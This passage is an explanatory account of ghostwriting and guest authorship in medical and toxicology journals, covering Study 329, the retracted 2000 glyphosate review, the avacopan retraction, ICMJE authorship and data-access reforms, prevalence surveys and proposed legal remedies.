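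The reanalysts had their own interests. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that Healy had been an expert witness against GSK over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid Jureidini, another team member, for his analysis in a case about this trial. They took precautions, such as coding events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and published their data so that others could check the work.

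### The original authors' defence

On efficacy, the two sides agree about the numbers but disagree about which ones matter. In a letter that Healy reproduced, the nine authors wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the extra measures because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients. They said they made the change before anyone knew who had taken which drug, and that the paper also reported the negative findings.

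If that is right, nobody chose the measures by looking for good results, and the switch was much less serious than it appears. The company's study report mentions an analysis plan from about two months before the unblinding, but Le Noury and colleagues did not find the plan in the report, and GSK did not produce it despite repeated requests. Even on the authors' account, these were secondary measures in a trial that had failed both its main tests, so they might have justified another trial but hardly justified calling paroxetine "effective".

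According to Healy, GSK itself described the trial as negative when it submitted the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2002. One of the reanalysts quoted the FDA's reply in a response to Doshi's *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (2015), a BMJ article on the affair. The FDA agreed that Study 329 had "failed to demonstrate the efficacy" of the drug in children. It also agreed that describing the negative trials on the drug's label would not be useful, so doctors could not have learned of the failure from the label.

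The authors objected that the reanalysts had coded harms with a dictionary that did not exist at the time of the trial, and had run no statistical tests on side effects. The first objection is fair about the coding, but it does not explain why the paper reported five suicidal patients on paroxetine when the company's own study report had seven. The second is weaker, because the trial was too small to test reliably for rare harms, and a doctor would want to know about them anyway.

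### What a signatory can check without the data

An author who has only the manuscript can check its consistency. She can see whether the tables add up, whether the text matches them, whether the conclusion goes further than the figures, and whether the discussion treats earlier studies fairly. These checks are useful and might have caught the conclusion "effective", which was drawn from four secondary measures. But she cannot tell whether the manuscript is true, because a table that leaves out six suicidal patients can still add up. She has no evidence to test the results against, so her approval of them is nominal, however carefully she reads.

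A recent case suggests that eminent and apparently honest authors are no better placed. On 29 June 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the main trial of avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. The paper's two academic authors, David Jayne and Peter Merkel, had requested the retraction. RheumNow's *NEJM Retracts Pivotal ADVOCATE Trial of FDA-Approved Avacopan* (2026) reports that an FDA investigation had found that people working on the trial reassessed the main outcome of nine patients after learning who had received the drug. According to the journal, the two academics had not known. The trial had 331 patients (Rheum Live, 2026), and no reader of the finished paper could have identified those nine.

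The FDA concluded that the drug's approval had rested on untrue statements about manipulated data, and proposed to withdraw the approval. Amgen, which sells the drug, responded that it takes scientific integrity seriously. According to *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, the company said that a research institute at Duke University had reassessed the outcomes and that it would submit the results for publication.

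One author who is competent and independent of the sponsor can inspect the records for the rest, roughly in line with the ICMJE's 2026 rule on access to primary data. But permission to look is not enough if the records are incomplete or hard to use. GSK gave the reanalysts access to about 77,000 pages of patient forms, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that in practice one person did the reading. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they examined. In the avacopan trial, the final dataset might have looked normal because the nine judgements had already changed, so an author would probably have needed the earlier versions too.

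### The 2001 paper today

The journal has not retracted the report of Study 329. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including charges that it unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped prepare and distribute a misleading article, the Study 329 report. The report carried no warning until 30 September 2025, when the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that readers should be cautious while it investigates. The notice appeared three weeks after George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking the drug, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction.

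By then other publications had cited the paper 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Doshi, a BMJ editor, complained that the notice mentioned concerns without stating what they were. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, finding that Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article is a consumer good or service under the local law. He did not rule on whether the paper was accurate, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). In April 2026 Murgatroyd was still waiting for the result of the journal's review.

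## The glyphosate review of 2000: twenty-five years to a retraction

Another journal did retract an article over hidden company authorship, but only eight years after the evidence became public. The article reviewed the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The editor who retracted it took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and scientists still dispute the retraction.

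### The review and the emails

Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, signed the review with two toxicologists, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of the Canadian firm Cantox. It appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in April 2000 and concluded that Roundup, under expected conditions of use, "does not pose a health risk to humans". In the acknowledgements, the three thanked scientists at Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments and through many other discussions". They also listed several Monsanto employees who had provided "scientific support" but were not named as authors.

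In 2015 Monsanto was waiting for the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, to rule on glyphosate, which the agency later classified as "probably carcinogenic to humans". William Heydens, a Monsanto executive, emailed a colleague about producing a new paper. He suggested using outside experts only for contested subjects such as epidemiology, while Monsanto ghostwrote the sections on toxicology. Monsanto could also add other scientists' names and save money by doing the writing itself, and "they would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He then wrote that Monsanto had "handled" the 2000 review the same way, according to KQED's *Emails Reveal Monsanto's Tactics to Defend Glyphosate Against Cancer Fears*.

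The email became public in 2017, during a lawsuit over whether Roundup had caused non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. Although an offhand remark made fifteen years after the event is not ideal evidence, Heydens had little reason to invent the story, because he was one of the employees named in the review and the colleague he was writing to had also been involved. Other emails support it. *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (Jacob, 2025) quotes a Monsanto scientist who asked whether "the team of people" behind this review and another study could have Roundup polo shirts as thanks.

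Heydens did write "edit", however, and the email does not show how much the three authors changed. If they reworked the draft thoroughly, they may have earned authorship. The evidence that Monsanto employees were ghost authors is therefore stronger than the evidence that Williams, Kroes and Munro were guest authors. New York Medical College investigated in 2017 and said it had found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers.

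Other Monsanto articles fit this pattern. The released emails detail how the company helped produce three reviews and a five-article journal supplement, all signed only by outsiders. There is clear evidence in only two cases that non-authors drafted text, and the emails contain no evidence that the outside authors did too little to deserve authorship. More often, Monsanto influenced the content in subtler ways while the published attribution played down its role, which is closer to ghost management than to ghostwriting.

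### Who relied on the review

Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral candidate in science and society at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced what happened to the review after publication through academic papers, government documents and the editing history of Wikipedia. They published their results in *Environmental Science & Policy* in 2025. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, they report that the review ranks in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations. It has 614 citations in Web of Science and more than 1,200 by other counts.

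Before 2017, people citing the review could not have known about the emails. In 2011, for example, the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and praised such reviews as the most credible sources available. After 2017 the information was public, but most people citing the review missed or ignored it. Kaurov and Oreskes found that the vast majority of papers citing the review did not mention its origins. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* reports that they found the same of policy documents. New Zealand's health service cited the review in guidelines for public health officers as late as 2024.

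On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. Editors who wanted to keep the review as a source argued that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it, but nobody had asked the journal to act.

Citations measure the review's use better than its influence. The New Zealand guidelines cited it only for glyphosate's low acute toxicity (harm from a single exposure), which is a separate question from cancer. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist at the University of Auckland, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that regulators have hundreds of experimental studies to consider. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said in 2017 that its assessment would stand even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the review.

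The review probably mattered more to people who could not examine those studies themselves. On a Wikipedia discussion page, a user who worked in farming in southern France described a safety meeting where a man quoted Wikipedia to argue that glyphosate does not cause cancer. The user added that farmers used the article as an excuse not to wear protective equipment.

### Eight years without a complaint

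On 25 July 2025, Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, investigated within a month, and the journal published the retraction notice online in November. The difficulty of the case cannot explain the eight-year delay before an investigation that took only a month.

Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him directly. He conceded in *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) that the journal could have acted in 2017, and blamed "two parallel information streams not connecting earlier". Lawyers, journalists and campaigners knew about the email, but apparently each assumed that someone else would tell the journal or that there was no point in telling it. American universities had likewise taken no action on ghostwriting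 because nobody filed a complaint.

This explanation is incomplete, because the emails did lead to corrections elsewhere. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received an expression of concern and long corrections, because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. Someone checking Williams's other work on glyphosate would soon have found the 2000 review. According to Jacob, critics had also warned the journal's publisher, Elsevier, in 2002 about conflicts of interest and a lack of editorial independence at the journal, and had raised specific concerns about Monsanto.

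The delay also made the case harder to judge. Kroes died in 2006 and Munro in 2011, and Williams, the only surviving author, did not answer van den Berg. If van den Berg had asked in 2017, the events would have been eight years more recent, though Williams might not have answered then either.

### The grounds for the retraction

In a notice of more than 1,000 words, van den Berg made several complaints, some stronger than others. Most concerned authorship. Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors, which he called "misrepresentation of the contributions by the authors and the study sponsor" (quoted in Nestle, 2026, *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*). The emails support this complaint well.

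He also raised the possibility that Monsanto had paid the authors and that they had not disclosed it. That would be a serious conflict of interest, but he presented it as a concern, not a finding, so it adds little on its own.

The remaining complaint is about the science. The authors based their conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies already existed. In reply, Christopher Borgert, a pharmacologist and consultant in Florida, and 65 other researchers point out in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026) that rival companies owned the missing studies, that Monsanto could not hand over its competitors' confidential research, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro disclosed the gap.

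This is a good answer to any suggestion that the authors hid inconvenient results, but it does not make the review independent. Monsanto had commissioned or run the studies, and its employees apparently then helped write the review's interpretation of them. An outside reader in 2000 could not have checked that interpretation against the study reports, which were unpublished.

Van den Berg relied on guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. The guidelines list undisclosed conflicts of interest among the reasons for retraction, according to Stieber's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe* (2025). Borgert and colleagues accept that the guidelines let an editor retract an article after losing confidence in its integrity, even without definitive proof of fraud. They object that van den Berg identified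 no flaw in the review's methods or conclusions.

### Was the acknowledgement enough?

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it properly. It declined to comment to Jacob on emails that suggested otherwise. An employee whom the authors thanked by name is not a ghostwriter by the strict definition. But the authors thanked the employees for exposure assessments, discussions and scientific support, which would not lead a reader to guess that Monsanto might have drafted much of the text.

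Borgert defended the acknowledgement in an Undark interview, *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper*. He said that authorship standards have changed since 2000, that he would expect a company to supply written summaries of its studies, and that people who know Williams laugh at the idea of anyone putting words in his mouth. He also noted that EFSA's reviewers had understood the authors' relationship to Monsanto. But those reviewers are specialists who read industry-supported papers as part of their job, and many other people used the review.

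When the interviewer asked Borgert to assume that Heydens's description was accurate, he said the employees "probably should have been authors" even by the standards of the time. He still would not call the review ghostwritten, because it had acknowledged them. So the two sides are closer on the facts than their language suggests, and disagree mainly about how serious the omission was.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Borgert has worked for Monsanto and Bayer, though he said Monsanto had no part in the editorial. Ten of the 66 signatories disclosed employment, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate. The signatories who disclosed no such work include Helmut Greim, whose own glyphosate paper is now under investigation, and Peter Boogaard, who edits the journal that published it. On the other side, the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Borgert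 and colleagues say the fund is linked to litigation campaigns against industry, and complain that van den Berg did not mention the pair's possible biases in his notice.

The published editorial also credited a Retraction Watch article to "Mozart M", naming the photographer who had illustrated it, Mike Mozart, instead of its writer. The signatories disclosed that they had used AI to search for articles, assemble their summaries into a rough draft, and check grammar and spelling. On the day the editorial came out, Borgert and colleagues asked the journal to delete the reference because its details were wrong, and the journal published the correction thirteen days later. The AI may not have caused the mistake, which does not affect the editorial's argument, but 66 authors and two outside referees did not correct it before publication.

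### Does a false byline invalidate a paper?

Borgert and colleagues consider it censorship to retract a paper without scientific flaws, and think the right response was a published rebuttal. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, took a milder position, telling the Science Media Centre that unclear authorship looks bad but does not automatically make the results wrong. Kaurov and Oreskes argue that fraudulent authorship is unacceptable in itself, however old or widely cited the paper is.

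A false byline can remove a reader's reason for believing a statement, though Jones is right that it cannot make a true statement false. How much of that reason it removes depends on what the reader can check. If a mathematician signed a proof that someone else had written, other mathematicians could still check it line by line, and the proof would be as good as before. Readers of the glyphosate review could check little. They could not see the unpublished studies, so they had to trust the authors to have read them carefully and weighed them fairly.

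If Monsanto had published the same text under its own toxicologists' names, it would have been just as accurate, but readers would have taken it as the manufacturer's case for its product and looked for a second opinion. The review seemed to be that second opinion because its byline listed three outside scientists.

This reasoning supports retracting the review without implying that glyphosate is dangerous. It also explains why later research does not settle whether the review should be retracted. Borgert and colleagues cite regulators and expert panels that had access to more studies and reached similar conclusions. Those assessments are good evidence about glyphosate to the extent that they are independent, and they make it less likely that the review misled anyone about the main question. But they cannot make the review itself a reliable source. A doctor or farmer who wants to know whether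 glyphosate is safe should read the later assessments.

A correction naming the real writers might have served readers equally well, and the three papers corrected in 2018 are a precedent. But nobody had established who wrote what. Borgert and colleagues fairly object that van den Berg apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgements, or an associate of Munro's whom the authors also mentioned. They might have told him. Without that information, he could have corrected the byline only by guessing, and leaving it unchanged would have kept a misleading claim of independence in print. Retraction was a defensible choice, though his case would have been stronger if he had asked those people first.

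### Two more papers under investigation

Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (June 2026) that the publisher Taylor & Francis was looking into two articles in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. They are a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review by Greim and three co-authors. Kaurov considers them more important to regulation than the retracted article. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited both in a 2018 document on glyphosate.

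In the same 2015 email, Heydens named Greim, Kier and Kirkland as people Monsanto might add to a future paper. The email is therefore weak evidence about the 2013 review, which had already appeared, and it does not show that anyone carried out the plan. A better lead emerged later in June, when the magazine Mother Jones reported, based on an EPA memo it had obtained, that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 review. According to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), which summarises the story, the EPA never told the public and went on relying on the paper.

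Kirkland denies the charge. He told Retraction Watch that he and Kier had taken sole responsibility for the writing, as they stated in the article, and that he had thought it important to ignore any suggestions from glyphosate manufacturers about their interpretation. One of Greim's co-authors also stands by their review. Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and pointed out that the Greim review listed a Monsanto employee, David Saltmiras, as an author. Unlike readers of the 2000 review, readers of the Greim review could see that the company had taken part, but they could not tell who had written which sections.

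Van den Berg has refused to reverse his retraction. In September 2026, US officials announced that they were expanding their scientific review of glyphosate, as Gillam (2026) reported in *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*. Taylor & Francis had not announced any result from its investigation by early December.

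## The authorship and disclosure reforms, and what they changed

The ICMJE, a committee of medical journal editors, published its *Guidelines on authorship* in 1985, fifteen years before the glyphosate review and before the ghostwritten articles on hormones and rofecoxib. Editors, drug companies and governments have since added rules to close gaps in the earlier ones. Most of these rely on authors to report truthfully on themselves, so it is hard to tell how well the rules work.

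### Authors, contributors and guarantors

The 1985 guidelines were a response to fraud, not ghostwriting. Robert Slutsky, a radiology resident at the University of California, San Diego, had been publishing an article every ten days. A university committee examined 137 of his publications and found numerous invented experiments and measurements. Many colleagues had let him list them as authors on research they took no part in. The editors wanted a name in the byline to mean the person had done enough of the work to take public responsibility for it.

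CrossFit's *The Death of the Author and the Birth of the Contributor?* describes a test one editor used to explain the idea. Suppose the lead author falls ill just before flying to Acapulco to present the results. Anyone who could give the talk instead and answer every question was an author. Few researchers knew the official criteria. In 1996, Raj Bhopal and colleagues approached 70 academics at Newcastle's medical school, and 94% took part. Three-quarters of those who took part thought there should be criteria for authorship, but few knew of any.

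Perhaps nobody on a large team could pass the Acapulco test, so in 1997 Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed in JAMA that journals print what each contributor had done, as film credits do. Some contributors would also act as guarantors, who would take extra care over the integrity of the whole work and answer for it. Without guarantors, the statistician might answer only for the statistics and the clinician only for the patients, and nobody would answer for whether the paper's conclusion follows from both.

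Many journals now list what each contributor did. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* policy, for example, puts the byline at the start of a paper and a contributor statement at the end. CRediT, a standard list that publishers began to adopt in the mid-2010s, offers 14 roles, including "formal analysis" and "writing – original draft". A guest author who claims the writing role has to tell a specific lie instead of a vague one. But CRediT has no role for taking responsibility for the whole work, and it does not show how well anyone performed a role. The ICMJE concedes that contributor statements do not settle how much work, or what quality of work, qualifies someone as an author.

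The accountability criterion followed in 2013. When the publisher BioMed Central looked into possible misconduct, it found that authors often claimed not to know what their co-authors had done. ICMJE (2013) responded by making each author agree to help resolve questions about any part of the paper. Authors need not have checked everything, but they should know which colleague is responsible for which part and have confidence in that colleague's work. The criterion mostly matters after something has gone wrong, and only if the authors are alive and willing to answer, which was not the case with the glyphosate review.

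### Naming writers and payments

None of these rules dealt directly with the hired writer. The first Good Publication Practice guidelines for drug companies addressed this in 2003. Companies were to apply the same authorship criteria to their own staff as to outside academics, and to make clear their part in analysing the data and preparing the manuscript. The guidelines were voluntary. Gøtzsche and colleagues noted in 2007 that only six drug companies had endorsed them, although 18 contract research and communications firms had agreed to follow them and recommend them to clients. A communications firm cannot easily insist that a client follow the guidelines, since the client can hire another firm.

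Professional writers mostly supported disclosure. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Woolley, Wager and colleagues called ghostwriting dishonest and argued that trained writers could help eliminate it. Disclosure also became more common. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011) and a correction posted beneath it, surveys of two medical writers' associations found that 62% of members' contributions went unacknowledged in 2005 and 42% in 2008. That is a large drop in three years, but much of the writing was still hidden, and members who answer such surveys may be more careful than other writers.

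A US law whose reporting rules took effect in 2013 requires makers of drugs and devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes the reports and can fine companies that leave payments out. Anyone can therefore compare an author's disclosure statement with what companies reported. But the reports do not show who drafted an article, and they may have no entry when the money goes only to a writing firm, as it apparently did in Wyeth's case.

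### Trial registration and access to data

Registration was meant to stop companies from hiding whole trials or choosing which results to report. Of the 274 trial protocols that Gøtzsche and colleagues initially identified in Danish ethics committees' files, 172 (63%) were for trials that researchers never began, completed or published. A doctor reading journals could not have known about these trials.

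In 2004 the ICMJE announced that, for trials starting from July 2005, its member journals would consider a report only if the researchers had entered the trial in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* now specifies 24 items for each entry and warns that registering a trial when submitting the manuscript serves none of the rule's purposes. Study 329 began in 1994, before the rule existed. If the researchers had registered their two main tests, a reader could have seen without a lawsuit that the four favourable measures were not among them.

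Someone still has to compare the registry with the paper, however. The ICMJE makes authors, not editors, responsible for explaining any differences. It also requires trial reports to state whether the researchers will share individual patient data. They cannot answer "undecided", but they do not have to share the data.

The January 2026 rule on authors' access to data comes closest to addressing the problem of academics who sign a company's trial report. Under the rule, every author has the right to review the supporting data, and when academics collaborate with a company, at least one of them should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Contracts for sponsored research should expressly provide for authors' access, and editors may ask which authors had access and took part in the analysis.

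The rule requires the academic to have opened the data, which is stronger than a right to see it. But it does not require the academic to rerun the analysis, and it does not specify whether "primary data" means the patients' original forms or a dataset the company made from them. This matters because in Study 329, an academic with access only to the company's listings would have missed the adverse events that nobody had copied from the forms.

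### Who checks, and what follows a breach

| Reform | Who checks | What can happen on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship criteria | The authors; their institution in a dispute | A corrected byline or an inquiry, with no fixed penalty |
| Contributor statements and guarantors | The authors | A correction |
| Naming medical writers | The authors, the company and the writer | A published notice, a report to the university, or retraction |
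| Trial registration | Editors, using a public registry | Rejection of the paper |
| US payment disclosure law | The government | Fines for the company |
| Access to data (2026) | Editors, if they choose to ask | The rule states no penalty |

An editor can check the registration date in a public registry without having to trust the authors, whereas most of the journals' other rules rely on people to report their own compliance.

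According to *Who Should Use the Recommendations?*, the ICMJE "has no authority to monitor or enforce" the use of its recommendations by journals outside its membership. For years it kept a public list of journals that said they followed them. ICMJE (2025) announced that it had stopped, because many of the listed journals did not follow the recommendations and it could not verify the list. The journals' claims had gone unchecked, as had the declarations that authors made to journals.

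False authorship also has an uncertain place among research offences. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* lists fabrication, plagiarism and deliberately hiding relevant relationships, among other offences, but does not mention guest or ghost authorship. The list is not meant to be complete, and concealing a company's role may well count as hiding a relevant relationship. A 1998 Danish order, quoted in the Council of Science Editors' *International Models for Responding to Research Misconduct*, explicitly counted "gross misrepresentation about a person's involvement in the research" as scientific dishonesty.

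Universities are the natural enforcers, since they employ the academics and the ICMJE refers authorship disputes to them. Some adopted specific policies, as the University of Washington's medical school did in 2007. But in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) looked for public sanctions against established academics linked to ghostwritten papers and found none. They suggested that it may be unclear what the academic did, that universities have to protect their staff from unjust accusations, and that the accused are often powerful people who bring in grants.

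Stern and Lemmens add that an inquiry into one guest author might draw attention to many others, which seems likely. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* (2024) pooled ten surveys and found that 20% of health researchers reported that their department routinely listed senior members as authors on every paper. A dean who benefits from that custom would find it awkward to punish a professor for signing a review that a company wrote.

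Professional bodies could discipline doctors, but Stern and Lemmens found no serious sanctions from them either. They cite a 2009 news report that Britain's General Medical Council had found an academic's declaration of "full access" to research material untrue. An editor who asks about access under the 2026 rule will receive the same kind of declaration.

Journals have mixed motives for enforcing authorship standards. Times Higher Education's *Phantom and parasitical menaces* reports an admission that editors have "limited capacity" to enforce them, and Stern and Lemmens point out that journals earn money from drug advertisements and from reprints sold to companies. Some publishers also sell writing services. Bernisson (2026), in *A portrait of commissioned literature*, found 844 papers that acknowledged InScience Communications, a writing firm owned by the publisher Springer Nature. At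 least 119 papers involving the firm appeared in Springer Nature's journals. She also describes a 2015 email in which the publishing group Informa offered the opioid maker Mallinckrodt discounts in exchange for 15 manuscripts. None of this proves that an editor ignored a false byline, but it does mean that a publisher investigating one may have a customer's business at stake.

### How common ghosts and guests are

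Two surveys of authors, covering articles published twelve years apart, come closest to a before-and-after measurement of the reforms. Both used the term "honorary authors" for guest authors. Flanagin, Carey and colleagues (1998), in *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors*, mailed confidential questionnaires to corresponding authors about their 1996 articles in six medical journals. Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, asked similar questions online about articles from 2008.

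| | 1996 articles | 2008 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who replied | 809 of 1,179 (69%) | 630 of 896 (70%) |
| Articles with a guest author | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Articles with a ghost author | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Articles with either or both | 29.2% | 21.0% |

The fall in ghost authorship was statistically significant, but the small fall in guest authorship was not. Only three journals were in both surveys. Flanagin and colleagues had included three smaller journals that published supplements, while Wislar and colleagues replaced them with The Lancet, Nature Medicine and PLoS Medicine. Some of the fall in ghost authorship may come from this change in journals, and ghostwriting had also become more embarrassing to admit by 2008.

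Wislar and colleagues tested one reform more directly by comparing journals that required authors to detail their contributions with journals that did not. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, they found no difference. The study covered six journals, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result makes sense because a guest author who is willing to sign a false byline can also submit a false list of contributions.

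The problem looks much worse in documents. Gøtzsche and colleagues' figure of 75% for company trials rose to 91% (40 of 44) when they also counted people who were thanked in the paper but seemed to deserve authorship. Only five of the protocols identified their writers. All five writers were company employees, and none was named in the published paper, even in the acknowledgements, although one had been promised a byline in the protocol.

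### Why surveys and documents disagree

Suppose a company's statistician analyses a trial and the paper does not mention her. In a survey, the corresponding author decides whether she counts as a ghost. He may never have met her, or may regard statistics as a service like printing. If he thinks she should have been named, he has to admit that his own paper misled its readers. Gøtzsche and colleagues could read in the protocol that the company would do the analysis and see that no statistician appeared in the paper, so they did not depend on his knowledge or candour.

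Gøtzsche and colleagues also defined ghost authorship more broadly than the ICMJE criteria, under which writing the protocol or running the statistics does not by itself make someone an author. The surveys covered a wider mix of articles, but the 2008 survey found ghost authorship in only 11.9% of research articles, so the mix cannot explain the whole difference. Documents can also miss people. Gøtzsche and colleagues had little chance of discovering an unnamed medical writer, because none of the protocols mentioned one.

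The same pattern appears within surveys when researchers change the question. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* found that 26% of respondents thought a co-author on a particular paper did not deserve authorship. The figure was 18% when the questionnaire referred to the ICMJE criteria, and 51% when researchers asked what each co-author had done and applied the criteria themselves. People seem much more willing to report that a colleague only obtained the funding than to conclude that the colleague was a guest author. Seventeen of the 19 surveys had response rates below 50%, so none of these figures is precise.

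Ghost authorship may be much rarer where no company is involved. In *And the credit goes to …* (2022), a survey of social scientists, about 3% of 1,878 papers had a ghost author and about 43% had at least one guest author, judging by the tasks people had performed. Academics evidently add undeserving names to papers even without industry involvement, but they have less reason than a drug company to leave names off.

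For newer evidence from documents, Bernisson collected 4,784 papers from lists that writing and research firms publish on their websites and from companies' internal lists released through lawsuits. Only 868 (18%) named such a firm in the acknowledgements. That figure alone exaggerates the secrecy, because 1,609 papers named a firm in the byline, mostly from one research institute that often lists its staff as authors. Still, at least 48% named no firm in either place. Some of the firms also do research or consulting, so the papers on their websites may not all have involved hired writing, and her computer search for company names will have missed some mentions. The result still suggests that acknowledgement is far from routine, more than twenty years after the first Good Publication Practice guidelines.

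### Guest authorship as fraud

Because universities and journals had done so little, Stern and Lemmens proposed that readers should sue guest authors. In law, fraud is roughly a knowingly false statement made for gain that harms someone else. Many journals require authors to sign a form confirming that they meet the ICMJE criteria. A guest who signs it makes a false statement and gains a publication, which may help with promotion, grants or work as an expert witness. The journal's subscribers are harmed because they paid for articles that meet its standards and received one that does not.

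If a subscription costs $100 and the journal publishes 100 articles a year, Stern and Lemmens value each subscriber's loss from one fraudulent article at $1. But under RICO, an American law against racketeering, victims can sue together and claim three times their loss, so 50,000 subscribers could claim $150,000. The law requires at least two related offences within ten years, so the likely target is an academic who signed two or more ghostwritten articles on the same product.

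For the companies, Stern and Lemmens suggest a different charge, fraud on the court, and rely on a 1944 US Supreme Court decision. In 1926 the Hartford-Empire company was struggling to patent a method of moulding glass. Its employees wrote an article praising the method, and the president of a glassworkers' union agreed to sign it. Hartford used the article to obtain the patent and later to win an appeal against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. The article's origin came out years later, when Hartford had to disclose its files in another case, and the Supreme Court overturned the judgment. Hartford argued that the article was accurate, but the court answered that "truth needs no disguise" and that the article should have been presented openly as a brief for Hartford.

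This reasoning fits the glyphosate review well, because its false byline also made a company's argument look like an outsider's opinion. But Hartford lost because it had used the article to deceive a court. Most ghostwritten medical articles deceive only doctors and other readers, so the Hartford case is a useful analogy but doesn't provide a remedy for them.

One objection to suing the academics is that the First Amendment protects what people publish. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (2012) replied that free speech does not shield fraud, as Medical Xpress (2012) reported. That is correct, but a plaintiff must first prove the fraud by showing that the academic knew the statement was false. The authorship criteria contain words such as "substantial" and "critically" that reasonable people interpret differently, so an academic who read two drafts and agreed with them could sincerely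 believe that she qualified. The ICMJE's later change from "revising" to "reviewing" makes her defence easier.

The harm is also debatable. Subscribers pay for a year of articles, and a judge might doubt that any of them would have paid less. In the closest precedent that Stern and Lemmens cite, the US government accused a drugmaker of causing false claims for Medicare payments, partly through ghostwritten articles. The court let the case continue, apparently because of what the articles claimed about the drug rather than who had signed them.

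The argument may also apply too broadly. Stern and Lemmens have industry-controlled research in mind, but a department head who signs the same form for a student's paper makes the same false statement. If that is fraud, a large share of medical professors may be guilty of it. Stern and Lemmens hope that the mere threat of a lawsuit would deter academics, who are not used to being defendants. It might, but it would probably also frighten honest authors who are unsure whether they did enough. Suing the companies seems fairer, since they plan the articles and profit from them.

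### Visible help or compliant control

The rules have made much legitimate help visible. Bernisson found more than 25,000 papers that openly acknowledge medical writing. Their readers can see that a professional helped, and often who paid, which readers of the Wyeth reviews could not. We can't tell from her collection what share of hired writing is disclosed, because she found most of the papers by searching for such acknowledgements. But together with medical writers' own surveys, it suggests that naming the writer is much more common now than it was in the 1990s.

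Critics reply that companies have learned to keep control while following the rules. Sismondo's account of ghost management already implied this, because a company that designs the trial and analyses the data does not need to hide the writer. Alastair Matheson, a persistent critic of the ICMJE, argues that its criteria help companies do this by allowing them to plan, finance and draft an article while academics present it to their fellow doctors as their own. He wants journals to report where an article originated as prominently as they list its authors. He also accepts that commercial bias would probably be much worse without the ICMJE's standards.

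One can easily imagine an article that supports the critics. Suppose a company tests a new migraine drug against too low a dose of an old one. It registers the trial in advance, analyses the results and hires an agency to write the report. A professor who recruited some of the patients opens the dataset, comments on two drafts and approves the final text. The acknowledgements name the writer, the agency and the company. Everyone has followed the rules, and the professor may have reviewed the work carefully. But the company settled the result when it chose the dose, before the professor had anything to review.

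An alert reader could still discover the problem, because the paper reports the dose and the funding statement gives a reason to look for it. This is an improvement on the older cases. But the critics are right that the byline gives the wrong impression of who was in charge, since the agency that drafted every sentence appears only in the small print at the end.

The journal *Neurology* instead required that any medical writer who produced the first draft or answered the peer reviewers be listed as an author, with full disclosure of the writer's interests. This puts the information where readers will see it. But a hired writer often cannot take responsibility for the science, and one who took no part in the research fails the first ICMJE criterion, so listing that writer as an author means departing from the standard definition of authorship.

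## AI help in journal papers: disclosure rules and measured use

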